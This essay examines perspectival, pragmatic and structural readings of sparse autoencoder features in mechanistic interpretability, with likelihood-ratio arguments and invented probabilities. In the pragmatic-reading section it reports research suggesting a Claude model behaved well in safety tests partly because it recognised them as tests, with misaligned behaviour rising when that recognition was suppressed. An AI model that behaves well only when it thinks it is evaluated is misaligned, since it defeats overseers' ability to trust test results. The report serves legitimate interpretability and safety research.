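# Which observations could decide between perspectival, pragmatic and structural readings of neural network features

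## Features, dictionaries and three readings of them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Engineers choose the network's layout and training data, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers inside it, and nobody records what each number is for. Researchers therefore study the finished network by measuring and altering its internal activity. They describe much of what they find in terms of features. A feature is a recurring element of that activity that accompanies something recognisable in the input, such as Arabic text or the name of a day of the week.

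Researchers need a method to extract features from a network, and different methods, or two runs of the same method, yield different sets. One response is that the network has features of its own, which the methods so far find imperfectly. Another is that features are only a convenient way of describing the network. The perspectival, pragmatic and structural positions fall between these two. Philosophers of science developed them for other subjects, mainly physics and biology, and some interpretability researchers now hold views close to them, though not always under those names.

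### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each word or word fragment, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the activation. The activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction in this activation space is a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation and a direction is how far the activation extends along that direction. To calculate it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

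Many entries, or neurons, respond in several unrelated contexts rather than to a single thing, such as days of the week. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron (*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, 2025).

Three arrows of length one, drawn from the same point in a plane and 120 degrees apart, show how two dimensions can hold three features. If only the first feature is present, the activation is the first arrow. Its dot product with itself is 1, and with each of the others −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero then correctly shows one feature present and two absent. If the first two features are present together, the activation is the sum of their arrows, and its dot product with each of them is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition makes these values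 less accurate whenever features coincide, so it is useful only if few features are active at a time. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, and any two of them interfere much less.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one in order to undo superposition. Its encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries and computes a list $\mathbf{f}$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $n$. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard form,

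$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix, $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active on a given input. A feature therefore consists of a direction from the decoder and a rule from the encoder for when the feature is active. Some papers call a feature a latent. The $m$ features of an SAE form its dictionary, so $m$ is the dictionary's size.

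Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could copy the activation perfectly using an arbitrary combination of features. Researchers usually hold every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to length one, since shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $\mathbf{d}_i$ could otherwise lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Some versions cap the number of active features instead of using a penalty.

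The researcher chooses both $\lambda$ and $m$ before training. The loss has no term for what the network's later layers do or for human concepts, so a low loss shows only that the dictionary reconstructs activations accurately using few features at a time. It does not show whether the network uses those features.

The word *feature* is also ambiguous. It sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, and *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that leading papers use it both ways. The essay borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, the internal item that carries the information, and its content, which is what the item represents. An SAE's features are vehicles, and the label "Tuesday" on one of them is a researcher's hypothesis about its content.

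### Comparing and removing features

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product, so the cosine of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8. Two features from different dictionaries count as a match when their cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. At that threshold, (1, 0) matches (0.8, 0.6) but not (0.6, 0.8), where the cosine is 0.6.

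A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a given group of directions. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) yield every vector whose third entry is zero, such as (3, −2, 0). Two dictionaries can yield the same subspace without having any features in common. One could consist of the three axes of ordinary space, and the other of (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). None of the nine cosines between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no features match, but one can build every vector in the space from either set.

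Ablation means removing one feature's contribution from an activation and then running the rest of the network. If the activation is (5, 1) and a feature with direction (1, 0) is active at strength 3, ablation leaves (2, 1). The researcher then records how the output changes.

### Parts of the network, or instruments of description

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) set out the first pole in order to question it. Smith, then on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, split the familiar slogan that networks represent features of the input as directions into two claims. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in activation space, and the strong claim is that all or the vast majority are. Much SAE research also assumes monosemanticity, which means that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand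 in isolation. Together, the strong claim and monosemanticity imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the entire computation.

Smith thought the weak claim was well supported and the strong one much more speculative. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a large enough dictionary may list the nine combinations, such as red circle, and miss how the model composes them. A network might also keep an internal count of steps, like a loop counter in a program, that has a definite function but corresponds to nothing in the input. In small models, Smith had found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural within one circuit, but whose strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. Smith argued that a feature's meaning depends on its use in the network. Smith was unsure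 whether anyone firmly held the full hypothesis, but found that it underlay a proposed safety strategy of listing every feature and checking whether each is safe.

These doubts count more against catalogues of simple concepts than against realism itself. A realist can believe that a network has definite internal variables but that SAEs recover them badly, or that many of them make no sense to a human reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are realists of this kind. They describe features as "unseen entities that we must posit and discover like subatomic particles" but do not assume that these take the form SAEs look for. On their definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it gives at each layer closely match the network's own, so matching its outputs is not enough. To recover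 the true algorithm, such a realist still needs evidence that singles it out from its rivals, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes.

The opposite view treats features only as instruments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, connect this view with Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that a theory need only predict observable outcomes correctly and that one may accept it without believing what it says about the unobservable. A researcher who takes this approach to an SAE uses its features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. A stricter instrumentalist would add that, beyond prediction and control, there is nothing to be right or wrong about.

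Joshi and colleagues argue that much interpretability research claims to describe what is really in a network but shows only that a description works. Their example is BERT, an earlier language model. A simple classifier trained on BERT's activations identifies a word's part of speech with over 97% accuracy. But when researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, which suggests that it made little use of that information.

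An example shows how the middle positions differ from these two and from one another. Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs on the same layer of a language model. The small dictionary has one feature that is active on the name of any day of the week. The large one has seven, one for each day, and their directions form a ring in calendar order when projected onto a suitable plane. A realist thinks there is a fact about which of these eight features, if any, really belong to the network. An instrumentalist thinks this question is pointless once both dictionaries describe the activations well.

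### The perspectival reading

On the perspectival reading, a claim that a network has a certain feature is true or false of the network, but only relative to a standpoint, such as an extraction method or a dictionary size.

The perspectival reading comes from perspectival realism. Ronald Giere, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), compared scientific theories to maps of the earth in different projections. Michela Massimi later defined the position as the claim that scientific knowledge is situated in a historical period, a culture or both. She also holds that scientific claims are true or false because of states of affairs that do not depend on any perspective. In their introduction to the collection *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), Massimi and McCoy note that perspectivists typically share the realist's idea of truth as correspondence with the way things are. A dictionary size is a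 more limited perspective than a historical period or a culture, and is closer to Giere's map projection.

A perspectivist holds that the network has one day-of-the-week feature at the small dictionary size and seven at the large size, and that both statements describe the network. Either could have been false, since an SAE that grouped Tuesdays with tractors might have got the network wrong. But the perspectivist denies that either count is correct independently of any dictionary.

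How far this differs from realism depends on what one says about the thing being viewed. *Perspectives in and on Quantum Theory* (2026) uses the story of the blind men and the elephant to argue that if one can say in absolute terms what the perspectives are perspectives on, perspectivism "collapses into a more traditional realism". If we could describe the ring of days without relying on any particular method, the two dictionaries would be two partial views of it, and a realist could accept both. In a chapter of the same collection, the philosopher Hasok Chang avoids this collapse by going further than Massimi and denying that anyone can state a fact outside a conceptual framework. Of the two versions, Massimi's fits the thesis above, since in it the network determines whether a claim made from a given standpoint is true.

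Among interpretability researchers, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come near this reading in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, with the principle that every inference about a mechanism depends on how it was measured. They add that SAE features are not the only way to decompose a network's activity, that is, to divide its activations into parts. The principle alone is compatible with realism, because a thermometer's reading also depends on the thermometer. Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that what an interpreter can establish about a model is relative to the interactions available. For example, someone who can only look at and weigh two iron filings, one of them magnetised, can't tell them apart, but someone with a magnet can. A realist may again reply that the filings already differed before anyone used the magnet.

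### The pragmatic reading

On the pragmatic reading, a researcher accepts a feature because it serves a stated aim, and only to the extent that it does, without making any further claim about the network.

Chang supplies the philosophical model. He takes knowledge to be an ability to achieve aims, and his central notion is operational coherence, which actions have when they fit together in a way that tends to achieve their aim. He illustrates the role of purpose with a puzzle from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The puzzle is whether the man goes round the squirrel. Chang answers that he does if he wants to fence the squirrel in, but not if he wants to see whether a wound on its back has healed.

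The pragmatist treats the number of day-of-the-week features the same way. A single feature is enough to find every passage about scheduling, but explaining why the model confuses Tuesday with Thursday requires all seven. The pragmatist says each choice is right for its job. This view denies only that any question remains once everyone's purposes have been met, and doesn't imply that the unused features are false.

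Chang claims more. He proposes that a statement is true in given circumstances if a coherent activity needs it, and he regards such coherence as the only way in which the world constrains what we know. The pragmatic reading of features keeps his test but leaves out his theory of truth. That brings it close to the instrumentalist pole. But an instrumentalist is content with any dictionary that fits the observations, while a pragmatist may accept only one of two that fit equally well, because only that one helps with the task.

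The best-known statement of a similar attitude is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and turned to proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for a safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how well they traded reconstruction against sparsity, and in retrospect could not say what a given reconstruction error meant. It learned more from tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this proved mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the approach with a success at Anthropic. Researchers there suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. When they subtracted a direction associated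 with that recognition, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. For this purpose, it did not matter whether the direction was the network's one true "this is a test" feature.

All of this is a policy for choosing research, and a realist who thinks the network's true features cannot yet be found could adopt it unchanged. The DeepMind team did not rule out that more ambitious work would eventually succeed.

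### Against one true decomposition

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on both of these readings. It objects to the phrases "ground truth network features" and "carving neural networks at their joints", each taken from a survey of the field, because they assume without argument that a network has a single natural decomposition, whatever one wants to explain. This assumption affects how researchers interpret results. When a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting, many researchers see a defect in the method, but it is a defect only if there was one correct level of detail to find.

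Williams and colleagues draw their positive case from the life sciences. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an organism, an organ or a cell. A neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level and the opening and closing of ion channels at the level below. No level is uniquely mechanistic or more real than the others, and which matters most depends largely on the researcher's aims. They therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the use of several models that may cut across one another, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

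The argument has two steps, and the second does not follow from the first. The first is that mechanisms nest inside mechanisms, so we should expect more than one correct decomposition. A realist can agree, since neurons and ion channels both exist. The single feature for days of the week and the seven narrower ones might be related in the same way. The second step is that usefulness is the standard for judging decompositions. Supporting it requires cases in which two decompositions are both useful but cut across each other, so that neither refines the other. Whether networks contain such cases is an empirical question.

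### The structural reading

According to the structural reading, only the pattern of relations among features is real. An individual feature exists only as a position in that pattern.

John Worrall revived this idea for physics in *Structural realism: The best of both worlds?* (1989). Past theories were often successful but wrong about what exists, which is a reason to distrust present ones. Worrall replied that mathematical structure tends to survive a change of theory even when the entities do not (as summarised in Culcu, 2025, *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*). His standard example is Augustin Fresnel's account of light. Fresnel believed in an elastic ether, which physicists later gave up, but his equations reappear in Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. James Ladyman went further, holding that structure is all there is, not just all that science can know. He defends this view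 with Don Ross in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007).

A structuralist looking at the two dictionaries accepts that the days form a ring, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday and Sunday leading back to Monday, but denies that any one direction is the Tuesday feature. On this view, another SAE could divide the same plane into quite different directions, with none matching, and still capture everything real about it. A cautious structuralist counts only the relational structure as real, meaning which items are near or linked to which. A bolder one also counts the metric geometry, meaning the actual distances and angles. J. E. Wolff, another contributor to the perspectivism collection, distinguishes the structural realist, who looks for what many models of one thing have in common, from the perspectival realist, who looks for how their differences complement one another.

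Joshi and colleagues lean towards this reading in their philosophical appendix. They point out that mathematical results about what a method can recover always identify a class of equivalent sets of hidden variables rather than a unique set, in the way that Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. How far this supports structuralism depends on the class. If its members differ only in the order and scale of the variables, every individual direction is preserved, and a realist has no reason to object. Individual features lose their privileged status only if the class also allows their directions to mix, as in the example of the three axes. Hu and colleagues make the corresponding empirical suggestion that the stable organisation of a network may lie at a higher level than the units a researcher began with.

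Culcu tried to find out which structuralist position machine-learning researchers take for granted. Culcu classified five papers by whether they treat the components of a network as things or as mere nodes, whether they present structure as discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether that structure is empirical or mathematical. Three papers fell under structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. One was eliminative, admitting only structures, and one was non-eliminative, keeping entities but defining them by their position. None was structural realist.

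The result reveals little about the study of features. One person did all the coding and chose the five papers partly because they were accessible to a non-specialist. The papers date from 2016 to 2020, before researchers began to apply SAEs to language models. Culcu sets out only one case at length, Zachary Lipton's essay on interpretability. The main evidence for "imposed" in that case is a passage about why people want interpretable models, which leaves open where the structure inside a network comes from. The labels also matter, because this scheme would class Ladyman's position, which denies that there are any things beneath the relations, as "eliminative" rather than "realist".

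## What each reading predicts and how an observation can count for it

A result supports one reading over another only if it is more probable on the first reading than on the second. A result can therefore fit a reading without supporting it. For example, when two sparse autoencoders give partly different features for the same layer, a perspectivist, a pragmatist and a structuralist can each say they expected this.

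### Likelihood ratios

Let $E$ be an observation and let $A$ and $B$ be two readings. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

that is, the probability of $E$ if $A$ is true, divided by its probability if $B$ is true. $E$ favours $A$ over $B$ if the ratio is greater than 1, and $B$ over $A$ if it is less than 1. Philosophers call this rule the law of likelihood and associate it with Ian Hacking.

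Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher trains two SAEs on one layer with identical settings but different random seeds, which fix the values that each SAE starts from. The researcher might then observe either of the following:

- **Some features differ between seeds.** A number of features in one dictionary have no match in the other.
- **An intervention carries over although no single feature matches.** Altering a certain group of features in one dictionary makes the model write "Wednesday" instead of "Tuesday". None of the group has a match in the other dictionary. The researcher works out the equivalent change there from the relations among the features, and the model again writes "Wednesday".

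The pragmatic column below is for the strong version of that reading, which says that no decomposition is best for every task.

| Invented probabilities | Perspectival | Pragmatic | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some features differ between seeds | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| No feature in the group has a match | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The intervention carries over, given no match | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
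| No match, and the intervention carries over | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

SAE training can produce different results from different starting points, so almost anyone would expect some features to differ between runs. The largest ratio in the top row is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who initially gave each reading a probability of one third would now give the structural reading about 35%.

The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it. A perspectivist expects dictionaries of the same network to be translatable, but also expects identical settings to produce much the same features. A strong pragmatist has no particular reason to expect a dictionary that nobody chose for the task to succeed. In the bottom row, the structural figure is 3 times the perspectival figure and 6 times the pragmatic one. The same person, starting with a probability of one third for each reading, would end at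 67% for the structural reading, 22% for the perspectival and 11% for the pragmatic.

Nobody can look such probabilities up, and researchers will disagree about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* handles disagreement by giving each person a separate set of likelihoods and applying the law to each set. One researcher may put the structural figure at 0.6 and another at 0.4, and they may still agree on which reading the result favours. The size of a ratio is harder to interpret. According to *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), Hacking himself came to doubt that a ratio of, say, 3 means the same strength of evidence in every application. The article argues that statisticians can solve this by calibrating the ratio, but no one has calibrated it for philosophical readings of features. Researchers can still reasonably use which reading the ratio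 favours and whether it is close to 1.

The law is also purely comparative. A result might favour the structural reading over the pragmatic one but be even more probable under realism about individual features, so the comparison has to include realism too.

### Deriving the perspectival predictions

On the perspectival reading, the network determines whether a claim made from a given standpoint is true, so repeating the extraction from the same standpoint should give the same answer, apart from noise. A method or a dictionary size counts as a standpoint because a researcher can choose it for what it brings out and say roughly how it will affect the result. Nobody can choose a random seed this way, so changing only the seed should not change the answer beyond noise. A perspectivist could still call every seed a separate standpoint, but then no disagreement between dictionaries would ever count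 against the view.

If the researcher changes the standpoint, the features should change in a way that follows from the new settings. For example, a larger dictionary should divide broad features into narrower ones, and a method that assumes few active features should give different results from one that doesn't where that assumption matters.

Both dictionaries describe the same network, so there should also be a way to translate between them. For the days of the week, a translation might be

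$$f_{\text{day}} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{7} w_j f_j$$

where $f_{\text{day}}$ is the strength of the single feature in the small dictionary, the $f_j$ are the strengths of the seven features in the large one, and the $w_j$ are weights. The researcher fits the weights on some texts and tests them on others. The simplicity of the rule matters. One can always rebuild an activation from one dictionary and feed the result to the other dictionary's encoder. If both SAEs reconstruct well, this gives nearly the right answer, but it shows only that both SAEs describe the same activations.

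A realist will also accept simple translations, so the perspectivist needs something more to distinguish the two views. One candidate is the direction of translation. We can work out the strength of the single feature from the seven, but we can't use the single feature to distinguish Tuesday from Thursday. If all the other dictionaries could be derived from one dictionary in this way, and it couldn't be derived from any of them, a realist could reasonably call it the network's own. A perspectivist should instead expect each dictionary to contain something that the others leave out. Finding many good decompositions is not enough to support perspectivism because, as Massimi and McCoy point out, perspectivism entails pluralism but not the reverse.

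### Deriving the structural predictions

If only the relations among features are real, individual features may appear or disappear when the researcher changes the seed or the method, but the relations should recur. A cautious structuralist predicts that Tuesday will lie between Monday and Wednesday in every dictionary. A bolder one also predicts that the angles between days will recur. Neighbouring days would be 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle.

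Recurrence alone is not enough to support the structural reading, because a method can impose relations itself. Culcu associates structural idealism with the view that representations are artifacts of a network's architecture and loss function. Applied to SAEs, structural idealism predicts that relations will recur between seeds, because all the runs share a loss, but will change with a very different method. The structural reading compared here is realist, so it predicts that relations will also recur between methods.

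The structural reading also makes the causal prediction that interventions a researcher specifies by relations alone should work, because the network computes its output from its activations and, on this reading, what is real in those activations is relational. For example, rotating the activation by 51.4 degrees in the plane of the ring should turn Tuesday into Wednesday, whichever directions a dictionary uses to describe that plane. If the effect depended on one particular direction, and failed with others that preserved all the same relations, this would favour realism about individual features.

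### Weak and strong pragmatism

Weak pragmatism is the pragmatic reading as philosophers usually state it. It claims nothing about the network beyond a feature's usefulness, so it fits any result. If one dictionary turned out to be best for everything, a weak pragmatist would use it for everything. Because the view adds nothing to what one already believes about the network, accepting it doesn't change how probable one should consider any observation. A structuralist or a realist could adopt it as a working policy, so it isn't a rival explanation of the evidence.

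Strong pragmatism denies that any decomposition is best across tasks. Let $S(D,T)$ be the score of decomposition $D$ on task $T$. The claim is then that for every $D$ there is some task $T$ and some rival $D'$ with

$$S(D',T) > S(D,T)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the small dictionary scores 0.95 at finding passages about scheduling and 0.40 at explaining why the model confuses Tuesday with Thursday, while the large one scores 0.90 and 0.80. Neither is best at both tasks, which is evidence for strong pragmatism. But a third dictionary that scored 0.96 and 0.85 would beat both of them at both tasks, so this evidence always depends on which decompositions people have tried.

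Changes in ranking can also have causes that a realist accepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, though realists, hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. A person who wants rough control over a model needs less precision than one who wants a guarantee about its behaviour. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". If a small dictionary does best on a task because its labels are quicker to read, that is not evidence that the network lacks a true decomposition.

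Joshi and colleagues describe more exactly how tasks differ in what they require. Classifying inputs into two groups requires recovering the network's variables only up to an affine transformation, which may rotate, stretch and shift them but keeps a flat boundary flat. Steering a model, or pushing its output in a chosen direction, may require only the right subspace. Editing a single piece of its knowledge requires the individual variables. Anyone who has the individual variables also has the subspace, so a decomposition good enough for editing should also be good enough for the other two tasks. Strong pragmatists instead need to find a decomposition that is best for editing but clearly worse than a rival at steering, with equal effort spent on both.

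### Realism and the no-miracles argument

A realist about individual features expects any good enough method to find the same features in the same network. The best-known general argument for realism is Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument. Scientific theories successfully predict new phenomena, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So the theories are probably close to the truth, and the things they posit probably exist.

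Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice. They begin with the network, which, like a theory, condenses a mass of data and predicts new cases. Its success would be miraculous, they argue, if its internal variables did not roughly correspond to real structure in the data. They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. Suppose the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the representations it mentions meet three conditions: an activation must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and inserting it into the activation for another input must make the network treat that input as having the property. It would then be a remarkable coincidence, they argue, if the explanation did not approximately match the network's own computation. Their example of success is an explanation of how a small network does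 modular arithmetic, the kind used for hours on a clock. They concede that other explanations fit less well layer by layer.

The argument does favour realism over the idea that the explanation succeeds by luck. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each network has a unique idealised explanation, and here the likelihood ratio gives them little help. Joshi and colleagues show why, using an autoencoder with encoder $r$ and decoder $q$. For any invertible transformation $a$,

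$$q(r(\mathbf{x})) = (q \circ a)\big((a^{-1} \circ r)(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

The right-hand side is a different autoencoder, whose hidden variables are mixtures of the original ones, with exactly the same reconstruction error. For instance, one could replace two variables with their sum and difference and let the decoder undo the change. A sparsity penalty rules out many such mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can do about equally well. Successful reconstruction is therefore as probable if only the structure is real as it is if the individual features are real.

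A further difficulty is the base rate. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate explanations is true, that true ones pass a test 95% of the time and that false ones pass 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 19, but an explanation that passes has only a 16% chance of being true, because false candidates far outnumber true ones. These numbers are invented too, but interpretability researchers do examine thousands of candidates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a formal version of the no-miracles argument that avoids the base rate fallacy by taking that rate into account. To use it, researchers would have to estimate the rate for explanations of neural networks.

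### The predictions side by side

| What the researcher varies | Perspectival | Strong pragmatic | Structural | Realism about individual features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Same features, apart from noise | No prediction | Features may differ, relations recur | Same features |
| Extraction method | Features differ as the methods' assumptions do, with a simple translation | Methods rank differently on different tasks | Features may differ, relations recur | Good methods converge on the same features |
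| Dictionary size | Features split in a regular way, and no size yields all the others | The best size depends on the task | Relations recur at every size | Splitting stops at a definite level of detail |
| Network | Similar networks look alike from the same standpoint | No prediction | Relations recur even if features do not | Features recur if the networks learned the same variables |
| Fine-tuning | From a fixed standpoint, features change only where the network does | The best decomposition may change with the new tasks | Relations behind unchanged behaviour survive, even if directions move | Features behind unchanged behaviour survive |
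| Dictionary used for an intervention | The effect carries over by translation | Success in one dictionary gives no reason to expect it in another | The effect carries over without matching features | The effect carries over through matching features |
| Task | The best standpoint may change, but what is true from each does not | Rankings reverse, beyond differences in detail | Dictionaries with the same relations do equally well | One decomposition is at least as good as any other wherever its detail is needed |

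The perspectivist and the realist predict the same result in the seed test, but their predictions can differ when the method or the size changes. The test on different networks requires the extra assumption that the networks have learned the same thing, which none of the readings implies. A structuralist who found different relations in two networks could conclude that each has its own real structure. Fine-tuning (training a finished network further on new data) raises a similar problem, because the researcher must first establish which parts of the network's computation stayed the same.

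The intervention test most directly distinguishes realism from the structural reading, provided that the two dictionaries have no matching features in the relevant group. On the task test, if the dictionaries' rankings reverse between tasks for reasons other than level of detail, that would favour strong pragmatism over realism. It would favour strong pragmatism over the structural reading only if the dictionaries had the same relations. It would hardly help decide between strong pragmatism and the perspectival reading, because the perspectival reading also allows the best standpoint to change with the task.

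### Are the readings hypotheses at all?

Van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism inspired the instrumentalist view of features, would question whether the readings can be compared by their predictions. He argued that empiricism cannot be a factual belief. As PhilPapers' *empirical stance* summarises the argument, empiricists hold that any factual belief could turn out false, so if empiricism were a factual belief, it would have to be open to refutation even though every test presupposes it. He concluded that empiricism is a stance, a cluster of attitudes, values, goals and commitments, and that stances are neither true nor false. If the readings of features are also stances, no experiment can favour one over another.

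Chakravartty develops the worry in *Resolving Debates about Scientific Realism*. A stance includes policies for assessing evidence, and two people with different policies can look at the same evidence and one believe in an unobservable thing while the other remains agnostic. If both policies are rational, some disputes between realists and antirealists may have no resolution. Middlebury's *The Nature and Provenance of Epistemic Stances* (2021) attributes to Chakravartty the view that stances differ over how much weight to give to explanatory power. For example, someone whose policy is to demand an explanation of every success will find the no-miracles argument compelling, but Middlebury notes that an empiricist without that policy has no reason to be moved by it.

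The objection is right about weak pragmatism, which is a policy, and right that no experiment could force a committed instrumentalist to believe that features exist. But a realist and an instrumentalist can both check whether an intervention carries over between two dictionaries, or whether rankings reverse between tasks. The claims in the table can be true or false even if the attitudes people attach to them cannot. Stances may also contain such claims. Kusch's *Stances, Voluntarism, Relativism* describes van Fraassen's stances as bundles of values, emotions, policies, preferences and beliefs, and evidence can count against the beliefs. Chakravartty's stances do not include beliefs, so on his account a reading that makes predictions about dictionaries would be more than a stance.

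Evidence can bear indirectly even on a policy. One standard Chakravartty takes from van Fraassen is that a stance should not undermine the aims it is meant to serve. Suppose a pragmatist chooses features only for their usefulness on the task at hand, but finds that features chosen for their faithfulness to the network do better on every task. The pragmatist's own aims alone then give a reason to change policy.

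### Auxiliary assumptions

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, only together with assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, one can always blame an assumption instead. A realist who sees two seeds produce different features can say that the SAEs trained badly, the dictionary was too small or the cosine threshold was too strict. The realist can also blame deeper assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE is committed to the theory that features are directions and that few are active at a time. Some popular SAE designs also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important, since they discard weakly active features.

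Such excuses are sometimes correct, but they have a price, because a person must decide beforehand how probable they are. Suppose a realist is 90% confident that a certain kind of SAE works well. If it does, realism gives widespread disagreement between seeds a probability of 0.05, and if it doesn't, 0.80. The overall probability is

$$0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.125$$

If a structuralist gives the same result a probability of 0.50, the ratio is 4 in favour of the structural reading, even after allowing for the realist's excuse. Suppose researchers then test the SAE on artificial data with known features built in, and it finds them so reliably that the realist's confidence rises to 99%. The realist's probability of disagreement falls to 0.0575 and the ratio rises to almost 9. If the SAE misses the known features, the excuse becomes more plausible and the ratio shrinks. These numbers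 are invented to illustrate why tests of the instruments matter so much to this dispute.

Stating in advance what would count as failure also helps. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online audit of the evidence for SAE features, gives the example of a feature labelled "deception" by a researcher. The label would be in doubt if strengthening the feature did not make the model's output more deceptive, or if an SAE trained with another seed had no similar feature. According to the audit, most papers set no such conditions.

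Structuralists face an extra objection, which the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we say only that some relation with a certain structure holds among a set of things, we say almost nothing beyond how many things there are. For example, any seven features form a ring under some relation, because we can list them in a circle. Structuralists must therefore specify the relation before they look at the data. It could be the cosine between two features, how often they are active together, or what altering each one does to the output.

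### When agreement between methods is evidence

Several of the predictions concern agreement, and the usual reason for valuing agreement comes from Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). A result is robust if one can reach it by several independent methods. Wimsatt takes as a motto a line by the biologist Richard Levins, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Each method may be wrong in some way, but methods that are wrong in different ways are unlikely to agree by mistake.

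How much this is worth depends on the independence. Suppose that a method reports a feature with probability 0.8 if the network really has it and 0.1 if it doesn't. A single report has a likelihood ratio of 8. If two methods report the feature and their errors are independent, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 64$$

If the second method always repeats the first one's answer, the ratio is still 8, and the second report adds nothing.

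The philosophers Stegenga and Menon discuss Hacking's example of microscopes. When microscopes of different kinds show the same structure in a cell, the structure is probably in the cell, because the microscopes rely on physical processes that have almost nothing in common. Two runs of an SAE with different seeds are more like two microscopes of the same kind. They share the layer, the training text and the loss, so a feature that the sparsity penalty tends to create will show up in both. Two SAE designs differ a little more, though both represent activations as sums of a few directions. A classifier trained on labelled examples doesn't assume sparsity, and an analysis of the network's weights need not use activations at all. Mechanistic Validity recommends comparing all of these in a grid, on the grounds that an SAE helps to construct the features it is supposed to measure.

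In the worst case, the evidence is guaranteed to agree with the claim. Researchers often name a feature after reading the texts on which it is most active, then cite those texts as confirmation of the name. Mechanistic Validity points out that this is circular. The texts will fit the name whether or not it is right, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

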